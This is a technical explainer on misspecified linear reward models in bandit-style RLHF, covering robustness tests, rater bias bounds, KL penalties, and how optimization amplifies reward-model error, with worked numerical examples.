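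For a finite set of outputs, the condition has an exact test. For any d outputs with linearly independent embeddings, exactly one θ fits their rewards without error. The problem is robust if and only if every such θ ranks the best output first. This is sufficient because every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of these θ vectors, and any weighted average of vectors that rank the same output first also ranks it first.

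The earlier example with an expected reward of s² passes the test. The exact solutions are the straight lines through two points of the curve. All of them slope upwards, so the output with the highest s always ranks first, and LinUCB can learn to choose it despite the error. The same is true of any reward that always rises with s. But if s is the length of an answer and judges prefer a medium length, no straight line ranks the best answer first, and the learner will settle on an answer that is too short or too long.

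The test is also very strict. Suppose the reward rises with s, except that an answer at s = 0.50 earns a reward of 0.40 and one at s = 0.51 earns 0.39. The line through these two points slopes downwards, so the problem is not robust. This would mislead a learner only if it tried almost no other answers, which LinUCB is unlikely to do. With thousands of coordinates and outputs, such slight reversals are almost certain, so human judgments will probably fail the formal condition even where LinUCB works well.

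A more useful check is to fit the linear head many times to the same judgments, weighting the judgments differently each time and including extreme weightings, to see whether it keeps choosing the same answer for each new prompt. Fresh judges would then need to confirm that this answer is the best candidate. Ranking accuracy does not replace this check, since heads with high accuracy have chosen worse outputs in best-of-N tests. The check can reveal a failure, but passing it does not prove robustness because there are too many possible weightings to try.

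### Errors made by raters

A learner may also go wrong because the raters' preferences differ from those of the judge it is supposed to satisfy. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, M sources, such as annotators or reward models, compare the learner's output in each round with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's output with probability p*ₜ, and source m prefers it with probability pₜᵐ. The paper assumes that, for every source, the sum of |pₜᵐ − p*ₜ| over all T rounds is at most ω.

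When the reward is linear and each round consists of a single output, the paper's algorithm has regret of order d√(T/M) + dω, up to logarithms. Regret here measures the lost probability of beating the reference policy. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(T/M) and ω, again up to logarithms. Extra raters reduce the first term but not the second, because they may all share the same bias.

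For an OFUL-type learner that ignores the departures, regret can be of order ω√T. The proof uses comparisons equivalent to a linear bandit in which an adversary shifts the expected scores by a total of up to ω. An error of size c in a past score can change the prediction for a new output by up to c times the product of the two outputs' widths, so errors on unfamiliar outputs can change predictions the most. The paper's algorithm gives uncertain comparisons less weight, so no single error can have a large effect.

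With 10,000 rounds, four raters and ω = 10, the unweighted bound is 1,000 and the weighted one is 60, ignoring d, constants and logarithms. The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω. The paper suggests √(T/M), which is 50 here. This choice adds little to the bound if the true ω is at most 50, but there is no guarantee if it is larger.

The corruption model suits temporary problems, such as a badly trained group of annotators whom the laboratory soon replaces. It does not suit a constant bias, such as a lasting preference for confident answers, because ω then grows in proportion to T. Zhang and colleagues also note that treating the linear model's own error as corruption by raters gives a larger permanent loss, of order εd instead of ε√d.

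A laboratory could estimate ω by mixing in comparisons that a panel of experts has already judged many times. It would compare the raters' choice rates with the panel's and keep a running total of the differences. In the example above, ω = 50 means an average deviation of 0.005 per comparison. Even if all deviations have the same sign, detecting that at two standard errors takes about 40,000 expert-judged comparisons, four times as many as the learner uses.

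### A penalty for leaving the base model

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy also reduces the harm from misspecification. If a larger η again means a weaker penalty, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* gives a regret bound with an error term of order ηε²T, without a factor of √d. For η = 10, ε = 0.05 and 4,096 coordinates, ηε² is 0.025 per round, compared with 3.2 for ε√d. However, regret is now measured against the best penalised policy, which is an easier benchmark. In the hidden-output problem with 2.7 million outputs, if the reference policy produces them all equally often, the best policy at η = 10 gives the one good output only 0.8% of the time, so the learner loses little by missing it. The condition on ε must still hold for every prompt and output, and the same test applies as for the uniform error.

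### How optimization changes the error

The main objection to relying on any of these conditions is that training changes the outputs. A language model trained to score highly on a linear reward model produces more of the outputs that the reward model rates highly, including some that it overrates. The reward model's error can therefore grow, even if it was small on the first judgments.

How much the model overrates the chosen candidate as the number of candidates grows depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose the candidates' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two are independent and normally distributed. With 16 candidates, the one with the highest prediction is overrated by 0.04 on average, and its true reward is 0.16 above the mean. With 1,000 candidates, it is overrated by 0.07, and its true reward is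 0.29 above the mean. On average, error makes up one fifth of the predicted gain for any number of candidates, but choosing from more candidates still yields better outputs.

Rare, large errors are far more dangerous. Suppose the model overrates one output in 10,000 by 0.5, is exact on the rest, and the overrated outputs are otherwise typical. The root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs is only 0.005. A policy that multiplies each output's probability by exp(ηr̂), with η = 20, makes the overrated outputs e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to equally good ones. They then make up 69% of the policy's outputs, and the root-mean-square error rises to 0.41. The paper on KL-regularized learning acknowledges a related limit, citing studies that suggest a penalty may not protect against reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common than under a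 normal distribution.

A bandit learner has some protection against overrating outputs, because judges score the outputs it chooses and low scores contradict its high predictions. The learner can correct θ if the embedding separates the overrated outputs from the others. Otherwise, lowering their predicted rewards also lowers those of good outputs with similar embeddings.

This correction leads to a second difficulty. When the reward is not linear, there is no single θ for the estimate to approach, and the fitted θ depends on which outputs the learner has sampled. Guo and Xu (2025) demonstrate this in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*. In their example, the context x is either −4 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two actions. The better action is always worth 1/2 and the worse one 1/12, but the learner assumes that each action's reward is a weight times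 x, with no constant term. They ran LinUCB 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each, with a minimum probability of 1% for each action. The fitted weights clustered around two values, and the algorithm's behaviour also differed between runs.

Leaving aside the exploration bonus and the 1% minimum, two patterns of choice confirm themselves.

| Better action chosen at | Its fitted weight | Worse action's fitted weight | Predictions at x = −4 (better, worse) | Predictions at x = 1 (better, worse) |
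|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −4 only | −0.125 | 0.083 | 0.50, −0.33 | −0.13, 0.08 |
| x = 1 only | 0.5 | −0.021 | −2.00, 0.08 | 0.50, −0.02 |

In both patterns the learner chooses the worse action in one of the two contexts, so it loses an average of 0.21 per round. The rewards it observes for its chosen actions match its predictions exactly, so nothing prompts it to change. Adding a constant feature would make the model exact and remove the problem.

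Guo and Xu recommend weighting each judgment by the inverse of the probability with which the learner chose that action. The fit then approaches the best linear approximation for a fixed population of contexts, however the learner chose its actions. This works when the learner picks from 16 candidates with known probabilities, each above some minimum. For free text, the probability of a particular output is so small that the weights would be unmanageably large. In the revised version of the paper, Guo and Xu (2026) also conclude that smooth rules, which change the choice probabilities gradually as the estimates change, are more stable than rules like LinUCB that always take the highest rating. Sampling in proportion to exp(ηr̂) is a smooth rule when η is small. However, a stable policy can still settle on a poor choice.

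Some of the conditions withstand these problems better than others. Robust regions account for every mixture of tests by definition, so a shifting θ does no harm there. The conditions on the gap also hold for any mixture, provided they are true of every output training can reach. The average error ē doesn't protect against a shifting θ, because it covers only the outputs the learner has chosen so far and the best outputs in the same rounds.

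A researcher could measure the effect of optimization by saving the language model at several stages of training and collecting new judgments of its outputs at each stage. The researcher would then compute the original linear fit's average error at each stage, refit θ to the judgments from all stages, and compute the errors again. If the original fit's error grows during training and refitting removes most of that growth, the original fit extrapolated badly and more judgments can repair it. If the error stays high after refitting on plentiful data, no single linear function of that embedding describes the judges over the whole range of outputs that training produces.
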